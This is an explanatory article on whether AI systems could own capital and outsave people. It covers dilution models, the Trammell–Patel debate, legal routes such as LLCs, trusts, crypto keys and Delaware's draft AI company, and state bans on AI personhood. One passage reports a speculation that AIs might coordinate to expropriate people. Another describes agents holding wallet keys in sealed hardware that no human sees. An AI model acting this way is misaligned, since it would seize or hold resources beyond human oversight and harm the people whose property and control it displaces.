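# AI systems that own capital and save more than people

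## What does it mean for an AI to own capital and save more than people do?

An AI system that owned a business and spent almost nothing on itself could reinvest nearly all of its profits. Several writers on the economics of AI argue that such owners would hold a growing share of the world's wealth. Their argument combines an old idea in economics, that those who consistently save more grow richer than everyone else, with a newer one, that machines may someday do all the work that now requires people. Most of the disagreement is about the conditions under which this would happen.

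*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment in how much of a retail business an AI can handle. An AI agent (a program that pursues tasks with little supervision) called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices, hires staff and runs the shop from day to day. If a shop like this had nobody behind it who could claim the profits, it would still pay its suppliers, its staff and its computing bill. But it would have no children or retirement to pay for, so it would spend what was left on a second shop, and then on shares in other companies. Its human competitors would live partly on their profits, so they would grow more slowly. After enough years, the AI-run business would own a noticeably larger share of all capital.

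Capital is everything productive other than labor, such as a bakery's oven, a server, or an apartment building. Capital income is what people or companies receive for owning capital (interest, dividends, rents, gains), as opposed to wages. The return, r, is a year's capital income per unit of wealth. The saving rate, s, is the fraction of income that an owner reinvests. The wealth of an owner with no wages grows each year at the rate s × r.

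In an invented example, an AI-run company holds 1% of all wealth and people hold 99%. Both earn 5% a year. The company reinvests everything, so its wealth grows at 5%. People spend three-fifths of their capital income, so their wealth grows at 2%, leaving wages aside. After ten years people are about 22% richer, but their share of total wealth has fallen from 99% to about 98.7%. This fall in people's share is called dilution, and it can happen while their wealth grows and without anyone taking anything from them. The cause is the growth gap between AI-held and human-held wealth, here three percentage points a year. A higher return on AI-held wealth would open the same gap as a higher saving rate.

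### Property, manager or owner

Much writing about AI and inequality concerns AI that somebody owns. A data center is capital, like a steel mill, and if its models replace half of a country's accountants, the proceeds go to shareholders. *Agentic Inequality* (2025), for example, uses the phrase "agentic capital" for autonomous systems that can manage entire business processes, and warns that they could speed up a shift of national income from labor to capital. It also describes a better possibility, in which capable agents become cheap and widely available, startups can run operations that once required a large staff, and big firms face more competition. In both cases the income still goes to people, and the dispute is over how it is divided among them.

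An AI can also manage assets on people's behalf. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), from the law firm Fasken, explains a draft bill in Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies. The bill would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company" that needs no directors, executives or employees. An AI agent would manage the company, which could sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name. Every such company would still need a member, either a person or another company, to supply its capital and fill a role roughly like a shareholder's. The member would presumably be the residual claimant, meaning it would have the right to whatever income and assets remain after the company pays its debts. The draft is on hold until the state legislature returns in January 2027.

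An AI owner is an AI system, or an entity run by one, that holds assets and decides how to use their income without owing it to any person. Argentina has come closer to allowing this. Its executive sent Congress a company law bill on May 29, 2026, according to the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) describes the bill's "non-human corporation", which AI agents or robots would run and which could hold assets without needing human shareholders. A human would still be liable for its debts, but that liability does not by itself bring a right to its profits. On that description, a non-human corporation without shareholders therefore looks very much like an AI owner.

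By October 2024, some people had started calling an AI system a millionaire because of a cryptocurrency token. *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, describes the system, Terminal of Truths, as an experimental agent that the researcher Andy Ayrey built on an open-source language model and allowed to post on X. Its posts prompted somebody to create the token, Goatseus Maximus. Whether the system owned the money depends on facts such as who could legally spend it and whether Ayrey could have kept it for himself, not on the token's price.

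It can be hard to distinguish an AI that manages capital from one that owns it. If a company's AI manager makes every decision and the shareholders never draw a dividend, the wealth accumulates much as it would if they did not exist. The shareholders still own it, though, and have the right to stop this and take the money out. Dilution in the strict sense begins only when nobody has that right.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, predicts that successful AI-run corporations will accumulate resources. It adds that without such corporations, there is a good chance the returns would go to the few companies that develop and own the technology. People with no stake in those companies would lose ground either way, although they could at least hope to tax, inherit from or outvote human shareholders.

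### Why scarce labor has kept savers in check

Some people have always saved far more than their neighbors, yet they do not own everything. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel explain this by the role of labor in their December 2025 essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

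Trammell and Patel argue that capital and labor have been complements in the past, meaning each is worth more when the other is plentiful. A worker gets a lot out of a first hammer and very little out of a third. A saver who adds to the stock of hammers therefore lowers what every hammer earns and raises wages, because labor is now scarcer relative to hammers. If the return falls fast enough, owners as a group end up with less income than before. Trammell and Patel compare them to the few owners of all the oases in a desert. One owner who digs a new oasis gains, but if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that their combined income drops and the benefit goes to everyone who drinks it.

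The elasticity of substitution measures how easily capital can replace labor. Suppose capital per worker rises by 1%. If the wage rises by more than 1% relative to the return on capital, capital's share of total income falls. The elasticity is then below one, and capital and labor are "gross complements". If the wage rises by less than 1% relative to the return, capital's share grows, and they are "gross substitutes". Piketty's spiral requires gross substitutes, but the evidence is mostly against this. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not readily substitute for labor, at least in the United States. They also point out that inventors mostly look for ways to save labor, which suggests that labor is the bottleneck.

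Take away the shortage of labor and the check on savers goes with it. Full automation is a state in which machines can produce every good or a close substitute, so that human labor no longer limits output. (Trammell and Patel add that capital must be abundant. People might still work in such a world, and their wages might even be high.) In the simplest model of it, output Y is proportional to the stock of capital K:

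Y = A × K

Here A is the yearly output of one unit of capital. Ignoring wear and tear, the return on capital is A, however large the capital stock K becomes. Doubling the stock of robots doubles their owners' income, whereas hammer owners might have earned less after the same increase in hammers. Saving more therefore no longer lowers the return on savings, and nearly all income goes to capital owners.

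Wages also affect dilution because young people who start with nothing can save part of what they earn and come to own capital. Under full automation they would mostly lose this opportunity, because people without capital would have little income to save. The ten-year example above left out wages. That is a serious omission for today's economy, where saving from wages is the main way people without wealth acquire it, but under full automation the example would be close to accurate.

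According to Trammell and Patel, inequality in such an economy would stabilize only if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Even then, income inequality might settle at a Gini coefficient of, say, 0.95, on a scale where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. If some owners persistently save more than others, for whatever reason, or earn higher returns, as Trammell and Patel expect of the rich, the gap between their incomes and everyone else's keeps growing.

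The argument does not depend on why an owner saves, so it can also apply to AI owners. The essay is mainly about rich savers, their heirs, and the family trusts and charitable foundations they leave behind. In it, AI does the work and gives the investment advice but does not own the fortune. Readers immediately extended the argument to AI owners, and one comment beneath the essay predicted that people's share of capital would go to roughly zero. Patel also discussed this extension in a podcast interview he published in June 2026, with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas of Google DeepMind as guests. He argued that firms and agents that grow will become more common than ones that do not, so the economy will select for a taste for reinvestment, whether or not anybody designed it in. Trammell accepted that whoever does not tire of having more capital will save more and, in the long run, hold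 most of the wealth.

Imas questions the premise of full automation. He expects a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved, such as a diagnosis that software makes but a doctor delivers in person. In one of his experiments, people bid real money for an art print. They valued a human-made print much more than an AI-made one when only one copy existed. When there were 500 copies, the human-made print lost much of its value, while the value of the AI-made print did not change. If tastes like these are strong and widespread, labor stays scarce in part of the economy and wages keep a significant share of income.

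Imas said that nobody has the data to say how strong they are. Trammell guesses that machines will keep producing new kinds of things to want, as they have since the Middle Ages, when a Mongolian economist might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses and yogurt and would spend the rest of their money on singers. But he says it could go either way. Patel raised a further difficulty for AIs that own capital, which is that only people have this preference for people. An AI has no evident reason to pay extra for a human barista, so the more of the world's spending such AIs control, the less the relational sector can support wages.

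*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), which borrows figures from Trammell and Patel, predicts that ownership of AI services will be more unequal than ownership of other capital. But it expects that, without new policy, growth will be proportional, meaning that large and small holdings grow at about the same rate and the spread between owners stays constant. That may be a fair approximation for people, but the holdings of an owner with almost no expenses would grow faster.

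### What the claim has to assume

Suppose that full automation arrives, or something near it. For AI owners to dilute people's wealth without limit, all of the following would have to be true as well:

- AI systems, or entities that they run, can own property.
- No person is the residual claimant. If a shareholder, a creator or a parent company can take the profits, the wealth belongs to people, however little of it they spend.
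- The AI owners save a larger fraction of their income than people do, or earn a higher return, and keep this up for a long time. High saving with poor returns may get them nowhere.
- Property is secure, for AI owners and for people.
- No tax, spending rule or transfer moves enough wealth back to people to cancel the growth gap. (Trammell and Patel favor a steeply progressive tax on capital, and worry that capital would move out of its reach.)

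A legislature can decide whether an AI may own property and whether a person must be legally responsible for it, but how much an AI owner saves is an empirical question, and there is almost nothing to observe yet.

In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel in his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that their essay leaves its important premises unstated. The essay does state that it assumes a more stable world in which wealth passes down intact, high returns that favor large investors, machines that replace all labor, and little redistribution. Mowshowitz thinks it also assumes that the universe goes on supporting human life and that everybody respects private property indefinitely and at any scale, up to the ownership of galaxies. People must also remain the main holders of capital, keep control of their decisions, and invest sensibly in a world where machines outthink them. The tax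 proposals, he adds, require a working human government that can collect the money. He writes that the conclusion follows from these premises as a matter of basic math, but he does not accept them all. He also finds it funny that the essay treats charitable trusts as a growing class of owner and leaves out the AIs.

Mowshowitz sees problems whether or not AI systems can own property. They would find it hard to operate and transact without property rights, in an economy where they do most of both. But if they had those rights, they would "end up with all the capital", even if everyone continued to respect people's property. Both claims are weaker than he makes them sound. AI systems can transact through companies that people own, as the Delaware draft provides. And AI owners end up with all the capital only if they outsave or outearn people for long enough, with no tax to offset it. Mowshowitz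 takes it as obvious that the best returns would go to AIs told to seek them. He may be right, but the rest of his argument depends on this assumption.

Mowshowitz is also less troubled by unequal wealth itself than Trammell and Patel are. If he had a thousand times what he has now and did not age, he would not mind somebody else owning a galaxy. He worries that enough wealth turns into power, and this is where his doubts about property matter most. People who hold a small and shrinking share of the world's capital, and whose labor nobody needs, depend on others to honor their claims. He expects that AIs might at some point coordinate to expropriate these people while respecting one another's property, as has happened before to groups with wealth but no power. Expropriation would be much faster than dilution, which requires the law to keep working for everyone, including the people whose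 share of the total keeps shrinking.

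## Can an AI own anything under present law?

An AI system cannot own property in its own name in the United States, and no other major legal system allows it either. An owner has to be a legal person, meaning someone or something that can have legal rights and duties. A legal person can own a house, sign a contract, sue and be sued. Human beings have this status from birth. Legislatures have also given it to corporations and cities, and in New Zealand to a river, so a legal person doesn't need a mind. But a statute or a court has to give the status to anything that isn't human, and so far none has given it to software.

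The law treats software as something that legal persons own, not as an owner. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are a file that a company keeps or licenses, and the servers that run it also have an owner. When a customer pays an AI agent, the money belongs to whoever operates the agent, much as the coins in a vending machine belong to its operator. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract, but it binds the people or companies that use them.

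The federal appeals court in Washington applied this idea to ownership in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had tried to register copyright in a picture with his AI system as its author. The court ruled against him, in part because copyright belongs initially to the author and a machine cannot legally own property.

Under present law, an AI can hold wealth only through a legal person that stands in for it, or by controlling something valuable without legal title. Lawyers and programmers have worked out several ways to do this, which differ in who holds the title, who makes the decisions and who is entitled to what remains after all other claims are paid.

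### Companies without members

The limited liability company (LLC) is the most flexible kind of company in American law. Its owners, called members, set most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how to use an LLC to make software independently wealthy. A founder sets up an LLC as its only member and signs an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a certain program decides. The founder then gives the company the program and some money, and resigns as a member. The company holds title to everything, but the program makes the decisions and no one is entitled to what remains after debts are paid, so the program would be an AI owner in the full sense.

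The weak point is the founder's resignation, which leaves the LLC without a member. Under the uniform act on which many states model their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without one. Bayern argued that founders can contract out of this rule because it is not on the act's list of rules that an operating agreement may not change. Critics, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, doubt that a court would treat that omission as permission for a company with no owner. Bayern also proposed a fallback in which two LLCs own each other, so that each always has a member but no human is a member of either. Neither version seems to have reached a court.

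Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that the problem is wider than this one loophole. Public registers rarely show who controls a company, so people could serve as members or directors in name only while a program made every decision. This would give the program control but not ownership, because those members could still lawfully take the profits.

In the journal *Science* in 2023, Daniel Gervais and John Nay wrote that they thought the legal system was readier for AI agents than most people believed. They also thought putting an agent inside a company would be useful because it gives injured people somebody to sue. Nay went on to run Norm AI, which builds legal rules into AI systems and now leads the industry side of Delaware's project.

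In May 2026, a business called ClawBank claimed that its AI agent, Manfred, had registered a company in Ohio by itself. Ohio's form for a new LLC includes the company's name, a signature, and a local agent who can receive legal papers, but not the names of its members. Even a genuine filing could therefore confirm that the company exists without showing who may take its money or how much help Manfred had. To get a federal tax number, the company would have to give the Internal Revenue Service the name of a responsible individual, but that person need not have any right to the profits. Only the operating agreement would show who does. Without it, the safer assumption is that Manfred manages a company that somebody else owns.

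### Trusts, foundations and pets

In a trust, a trustee holds title to property and must use it for the benefit of someone else, the beneficiary. Software cannot be the trustee, because a trustee must be able to hold title. It cannot be an ordinary beneficiary either, because a beneficiary must be able to go to court if the trustee misbehaves.

A purpose trust avoids the second difficulty by naming a purpose in place of a beneficiary, along with a person who can enforce it. Courts used to reject these trusts unless the purpose was charitable, but many states now allow them. The Uniform Trust Code, another model law, limits most of them to 21 years, while Delaware and some other jurisdictions set no limit. A trust's purpose could be to keep a certain AI model running and to invest as it directs. The trustee would hold title and follow the model's investment decisions as far as the trust's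 terms required, and nobody would have a claim to the remaining assets until the trust ended. The weakness for the AI is that it depends on a trustee, a legal person whom a court can question, overrule or replace.

A foundation of the continental European kind goes a little further. It is a legal person with no owners, and its board manages the assets for the purposes in its charter. Since 2017 the Cayman Islands has offered a similar "foundation company", which can carry on without members as long as it has a supervisor. Cryptocurrency projects use it to hold their funds. The foundation holds title to the assets, and there is no residual claimant while it lasts. The board makes the decisions, though its rules could require it to follow a program's choices. Apart from Bayern's untested LLC, this is about as close as present law comes to an AI owner. The directors still have legal duties,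 so they might not follow unlawful instructions from a program, or ones contrary to the foundation's purposes.

The law can provide for something that cannot own property, as it does with pet trusts. Every American state lets people leave money in trust for an animal's care. A trustee holds the money, a caretaker spends it, and a court can step in. An equivalent trust for an AI would pay for its servers and electricity. But under the Uniform Trust Code, a judge can find that a pet trust holds more than the animal needs, and the excess then normally goes back to the person who set it up or to that person's heirs. In 2008 a New York judge cut the trust that the hotel owner Leona Helmsley had left for her Maltese from $12 million to $2 million. An AI owner would grow rich by keeping money it did not need, so a trust on this model would stop the accumulation almost as soon as it began.

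### Keys without title

A cryptocurrency account has no name on it. Whoever knows its private key, a long secret number, can move the coins, and the network does not check whether the key holder is a person. A developer can generate the key inside sealed hardware, so that an AI agent can use it and no human sees it. The agent then decides what happens to the money, and it can keep reinvesting for as long as it pays for its computing.

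Control of this kind is not ownership, just as a thief does not own what he has stolen. If a dispute reached a court, the judge would want to know who deployed the agent, whose money it started with and what those people had agreed. In most cases, including that of Terminal of Truths, there is an identifiable person who could answer these questions.

Sometimes there might be no person with a clear claim to an agent's coins, because its developer has died or gone into hiding and the agent earned the coins from strangers. Even then the law would not give the coins to the agent, because its rules for property whose owner cannot be found put a person or a government in possession. If someone dies without heirs, the estate passes to the state. Dormant bank accounts also go to the state after some years, and the state keeps the money in case the owner turns up. A person who finds a lost ring can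 usually keep it against everyone except the true owner.

The rules on dormant accounts fit an agent's wallet badly because they rely on a bank to report the account and hand over the balance. An agent that holds its own key has no bank, so a state might have a good legal claim to coins that it could not move. A finder's rule would give people a reason to track down such wallets, but it would also reward whoever hacked them first. The agent could still buy computing and trade tokens, but it would need a legal person to buy a building or registered shares for it, and it could not ask a court to enforce a debt.

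### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

The most developed American proposal is Delaware's draft bill for an Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, which Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez and Nay announced in Fortune (July 2026). The bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is a 36-page draft dated June 2. It is stricter in places than the announcement, which describes an AIC as able to sue at its agent's direction, whereas the draft would let only the member, the AIC's single owner, start a lawsuit in the company's name to enforce its rights.

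The AI manager would have to record every action it takes. The member would choose the agent and could change its structure, abilities and training. If the company lost its agent, the member would have to appoint another within 30 days and run the business in the meantime. The member could be one individual or one Delaware corporation, partnership, statutory trust or LLC, but not another AIC.

The member would have to put in enough cash at the start and keep the company "adequately capitalized". If the Secretary of State set the minimum at $100,000 and an AIC owed $300,000, including debts that may never fall due, it would need assets of more than $400,000, with at least $100,000 of that in cash or something close to it. It would also have to be able to pay its bills on time and have enough capital for its line of business.

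In exchange, the member would not be liable for the company's debts just because it is the member. A court also could not hold the member responsible for the AI's actions by treating the company as its agent or tool, as long as the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time. The member loses this protection if it used the company for fraud or a willful violation of law, which includes conduct the member should have known was prohibited. It also loses the protection if it caused or allowed business that it knew, or should have known, fell outside the company's stated purpose.

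The law professor Andrew Baker told the Financial Times that the liability shield would probably be "overly generous", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Fasken asks what would happen if an AIC did more damage than it could pay for. The draft has two clauses on this that are hard to reconcile. One protects the member from the company's debts, but the other obliges the member to add money whenever the company lacks adequate capital, and creditors could enforce that obligation. A large court judgment would surely cause such a shortfall, so the second clause, read literally, removes much of the protection in the first. Patibanda-Sanchez says in WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'* that the aim is to define who is liable, but the draft does not yet do so for damage the company can't pay for.

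All of this would happen inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with relaxed rules. A committee with ten voting members, among them the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, would decide whom to admit. The program would run for 30 months, each test would have to finish within 24 months, and the act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. Only organizations formed in Delaware could apply, and they would have to show that they could switch the agent off. An AIC could deal only with other organizations, so a shop like Andon Market, which sells to walk-in customers, would not qualify. The AIC would also have to tell those organizations about the trial and the liability shield before dealing with them.

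Accounts of the safeguards differ. Fasken describes limits coded into the AI, which the AI would have to check before acting. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reports that an attorney would review the logs. Neither requirement appears in the June draft, so both may come from other documents or a later version.

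The draft rules out only one lawful business, banking. Delaware Public Media describes the exclusion as "financial services", a much broader category. The difference matters for accumulation because, under the June text, an AIC could make investing in other companies' shares its stated purpose if the committee agreed.

But the profits would not belong to the AI. The draft defines the member's interest as its share of the company's profits and losses and its right to receive distributions of the assets. Either the agent or the member could decide to make a distribution, so the agent could not withhold money the member wanted, as long as enough capital stayed in the company. The member could also sell its whole interest, or close the company at any time and take whatever was left after the debts. For state tax purposes, Delaware would treat the AIC as a partnership and the member as a partner.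 If the member died or went bankrupt, it would cease to be a member, and an AIC without a member has to dissolve, which rules out Bayern's route. Because the member is the residual claimant, an AIC is a case of AI management, however freely the agent runs the business.

The draft may leave a gap, because it bars an AIC from being the member of another AIC but has no rule on who owns the member. A Delaware corporation wholly owned by a purpose trust would seem to qualify as a member. The AIC would then have a residual claimant on paper, but no human at the end of the ownership chain. The committee could refuse such an applicant, though the draft does not require applicants to name their ultimate owners.

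On October 26, 2026, Representative James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House oversight committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer to demand documents about the project by November 9. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency on AI-run companies* reports that he wanted records going back to January 2025, including "internal AI chat logs". Comer feared that the AIC would protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility for harm, and that hidden interests could use the rules to lock out competitors. A lawyer at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger had written the draft, and Delaware Public Media found that the state paid Norm AI $10,000 for consulting in September. Meyer pointed out that the letter came days before an election. Comer's party then lost the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy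 Roundup*), so from January a Democratic chair will decide whether to pursue the inquiry.

The Delaware bill had not gone to the governor or the legislature by the end of October, because the state's AI Commission still had questions about it, and Quinn found on November 19 that nobody had introduced it. It would need a three-fifths vote in each chamber when the legislature returns in January, because it imposes a $1,000 annual tax on every AIC. Delaware has a financial reason to keep pursuing the bill. Fasken reports that company fees and taxes bring in about a third of the state's revenue, and the Secretary of State has said that income from AICs is part of the rationale.

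### States that deny AI personhood

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that have introduced or passed bills declaring that AI cannot be conscious, be a legal person or have moral status. Most of these bills deal with personhood, and only those in Missouri and Ohio clearly mention property as well.

| State | Status | What it would deny to AI |
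|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since July 1, 2022 | Personhood |
| North Dakota | Enacted in 2023 | Personhood |
| Utah | Enacted in 2024 | Personhood |
| Tennessee | Signed in April 2026 | Personhood |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026; a favorable committee report followed by April 20 | Personhood |
| Missouri | Heard in a Senate committee in 2026 | Personhood, property, marriage, and the role of company manager or director |
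| Ohio | Bill under consideration in 2026 | Personhood, property, marriage and management |
| Kentucky | Proposed in September 2026 | Personhood, and use as a shield from criminal liability |

The date for Idaho comes from Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*. The Regulatory Review still listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June, but JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) had reported in April that the legislature had passed it, and AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) records the governor's signature. Other bills that The Regulatory Review listed as pending, including those in South Carolina and Washington, may also have changed status.

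The sponsors have mostly been concerned with blame and with people's relationships with chatbots. Representative Cody Maynard, who wrote the Oklahoma bill, says he wants to stop companies from shifting responsibility for accidents onto their software, and he also mentions people who try to marry AI companions (Public Radio Tulsa, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*). Representative Adrielle Camuel's proposal in Kentucky reflects a similar concern with criminal liability (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

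Laws against AI personhood change little about ownership in practice. Those in Idaho, Utah and North Dakota bar government bodies from recognizing an AI as a legal person, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, but no government body was doing that before. An LLC that a program controls is a legal person, and it owns property as a company regardless of the program's legal status.

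The Missouri bill would do more. According to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations*, it would bar an AI from owning property or managing a company, so it would forbid something like the AIC as well as outright ownership. But American courts generally decide who may run a company under the law of the state where it was formed, so a company that an AI managed lawfully under Delaware law could probably do business in Missouri unless the bill clearly provided otherwise. A ban on ownership by an AI also would not obviously apply to a foundation or a purpose trust, where the AI owns nothing and no person is entitled to the profits.

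## How fast would a thriftier owner's share of wealth grow?

Saving rates and returns are enough to work out how fast AI owners would gain on people, provided the rates stay constant. Let A be the total wealth of AI owners (above, the letter stood for output per unit of capital) and H the total wealth of people. As before, wealth grows at its owners' saving rate times their return, so A grows at s_A × r_A and H at s_H × r_H. The ratio A/H grows at the difference between the two rates, which is the growth gap:

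d = s_A × r_A − s_H × r_H

After t years, A/H is e^(dt) times what it was at the start, where e is about 2.718. The AI share of all wealth, x, is A/(A + H), which is the same as 1/(1 + H/A). If the share starts at x0, then H/A starts at (1 − x0)/x0 and shrinks as e^(−dt). So

x(t) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − x0)/x0) × e^(−dt))

Suppose AI owners start with 1% of all wealth and reinvest 95% of their income. People reinvest 60% of their capital income, rather than the 40% assumed in the ten-year example above. Everyone earns the same return r, and wages are not yet included. The growth gap is then 0.35 × r.

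| Return | Growth gap, points a year | Years until AI owners hold 10% | Years until half | Years until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.75 | 137 | 263 | 388 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 69 | 131 | 194 |
| 50% | 17.5 | 14 | 26 | 39 |
| 100% | 35 | 7 | 13 | 19 |

At a 5% return, AI owners hold only about 2.4% of wealth after fifty years, a share that would be easy to miss in national statistics. But Trammell and Patel expect returns under full automation to be many times higher than 5%, in which case the lower rows apply.

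The formula assumes that owners reinvest continuously. If they reinvested only once a year, AI owners would take 273 years instead of 263 to own half of all wealth at a 5% return, and 23 years instead of 13 at a 100% return. The figures for very high returns are therefore rough even if the other assumptions hold.

### People's wealth grows too

By the time AI owners hold half of all wealth, people's wealth has grown about 2,600-fold, and they can spend that many times more than before. This growth is the same in every row of the table because a higher return makes people's wealth grow faster but also gets AI owners to half sooner, and the two effects cancel exactly. Over the same period, AI wealth grows about 261,000-fold.

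That result depends on people reinvesting a good part of their income. If they spent all of it, their wealth would stay constant, and AI owners would hold half of all wealth after 97 years at a 5% return. The 2,600-fold gain is also an average, and people with no wealth to invest wouldn't share in it. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. Greater wealth also doesn't help people much in buying things that nobody can make more of. If AI owners wanted the world's best beaches, people would be bidding against them with a shrinking share of the money.

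The AI owners' share depends more on how much total wealth has grown than on how many years have passed. Total wealth has to grow about 5,200-fold before they hold half of it. If a shortage of land or energy ended growth after a hundredfold rise, they would hold about 12%, and after a thousandfold rise about 31%. Their share might still rise slowly after that if they kept buying land from people who chose to sell. Returns would probably not stay constant while an economy grew this much on a finite planet. Falling returns would slow the shift, but people would still hold the same share at any given level of total wealth.

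Dilution also makes total wealth grow faster, because it shifts wealth toward the owners who reinvest more. *Income Shares, Secular Stagnation, and the Long-Run Distribution of Wealth* (Petach and Tavani, 2018) describes an economy of high-income households and less thrifty low-income ones. Total wealth in that economy grows at the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by what each group owns. In the example here, that average starts at about 3% a year and rises toward 4.75% as the AI owners' share of wealth grows.

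### Returns and losses

The next table keeps the return at 5% and changes one assumption at a time. All the new numbers in it are invented.

| What changes | Years until AI owners hold half |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 263 |
| AI owners earn 6%, people 5% | 170 |
| AI owners earn 4%, people 5% | 574 |
| AI owners lose an extra 1% of their wealth every year | 613 |
| People save a tenth of their wages, and wages grow as fast as total wealth | Never (the AI share stops at 43%) |
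| People save a tenth of their wages, and wages grow 2% a year | 301 |
| AI owners earn an extra 0.1% of all wealth each year by working | 154 |
| People give 0.1% of their wealth to new AI owners each year | 151 |
| AI owners start with 10% of wealth | 126 |

Under full automation, when wages no longer matter much, the growth of AI owners' share depends most on how their return after losses compares with people's. One extra percentage point of return brings the halfway date forward by 93 years, while reinvesting 100% instead of 95% brings it forward by 33. If AI owners' return is low enough, their share shrinks. When people earn 5%, AI owners that reinvest 95% have to earn about 3.2% to keep their share, and even those that spend nothing have to earn 3%.

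A one-point difference in returns looks small next to the differences among people. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig 2026) uses estimates in which households' returns on wealth have a standard deviation of about five percentage points. But in that simulation a household's advantage loses about half its size in eight years. It is a much stronger assumption that AI owners as a group would keep an advantage for 170 years. At high returns, the proportional difference matters more than the difference in percentage points. If people earned 50%, AI owners earning 51% would bring the date forward from year 26 by less than two years, while AI owners earning 60% would bring it forward to year 17.

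*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes a "dual" economy in which people and autonomous AI systems each accumulate machines, and predicts that the AI-owned share will tend toward 100%. It does not specify saving rates. People fall behind because they keep running their own machines with their own minds, perhaps with AI as a tool, while the AI side becomes more and more productive, which amounts to people earning a lower return. They could avoid much of this gap by renting their machines to AI operators, or by buying shares in the AI-run side if it sells any. So the prediction requires either a barrier to doing so or a difference in saving rates.

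Failure, theft and confiscation work like a lower return. If an AI owner loses 1% of its wealth a year to hackers, its wealth grows 0.75 points a year faster than people's instead of 1.75, and if it loses 1.75%, it doesn't gain on people. Only losses beyond what people suffer count, because losing wealth at the same rate as everyone else leaves shares unchanged. If the lost 1% is destroyed, AI owners still eventually reach half of all wealth, but if it goes to people, the AI share stops at 43%. A wealth levy would work the same way as a transfer to people. When returns are 50%, the growth gap is 17.5 points, so a 1% loss makes little difference.

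### Wages, and AI owners that work

Saving from wages can keep AI owners from ever reaching half of all wealth. If wages each year equal a tenth of all wealth, or twice capital income at a 5% return, and people save a tenth of their wages, human wealth at first grows at about 4% a year instead of 3%. As the AI owners' share rises, the saved wages become larger relative to people's wealth, so human wealth grows faster. Once AI owners hold 43% of all wealth, both sides' wealth grows at 4.75% and the shares stop changing.

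In 1962, Luigi Pasinetti studied an economy of workers and thriftier capitalists in which, as Petach and Tavani recount, both classes end up with a positive share of wealth. Paul Samuelson and Franco Modigliani replied in 1966 that workers can end up with all the wealth if they save enough. *New Theoretical Perspectives on the Distribution of Income and Wealth among Individuals* describes a related model, in which people save for retirement alongside a class of capitalists, and finds that the retirement savers hold a larger share of wealth when the economy grows faster.

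These results depend on wages keeping up with wealth. If wages in the example grow at only 2% a year while human wealth grows at 3% or more, saved wages soon become small relative to that wealth. They delay the halfway point by 38 years and have little effect after that. Zamparelli's *Wealth Distribution, Elasticity of Substitution and Piketty* shows that if capitalists save more than workers, and capital replaces labor easily enough for growth to continue without more workers, the capitalists' share of wealth tends toward 100%, even though the workers keep saving. *Economic interactions and the distribution of wealth* (2009) likewise finds that in an economy that can grow without limit by accumulating capital, wages eventually have no effect on how rich one family is relative to another.

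AI owners could also earn money by working. If they earned 0.1% of all wealth this way each year, which is a hundredth of people's wages in the example, they would own half of all wealth after 154 years. This income matters most at the beginning. When AI owners hold 1% of all wealth, their capital earns them 0.05% of all wealth a year, so the extra 0.1% triples their income.

An AI owner might not keep what it earned from its work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* argues that once AI can do every essential task, nearly all income will go to physical capital, including computers and robots, and almost none to people's work or to AI software. Software can be copied onto whatever hardware exists, so hardware runs short. An AI consultant that rented its servers would therefore pay most of its fees to the servers' owner. If it owned the servers, it would keep that money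 as a return on capital, which belongs in r_A.

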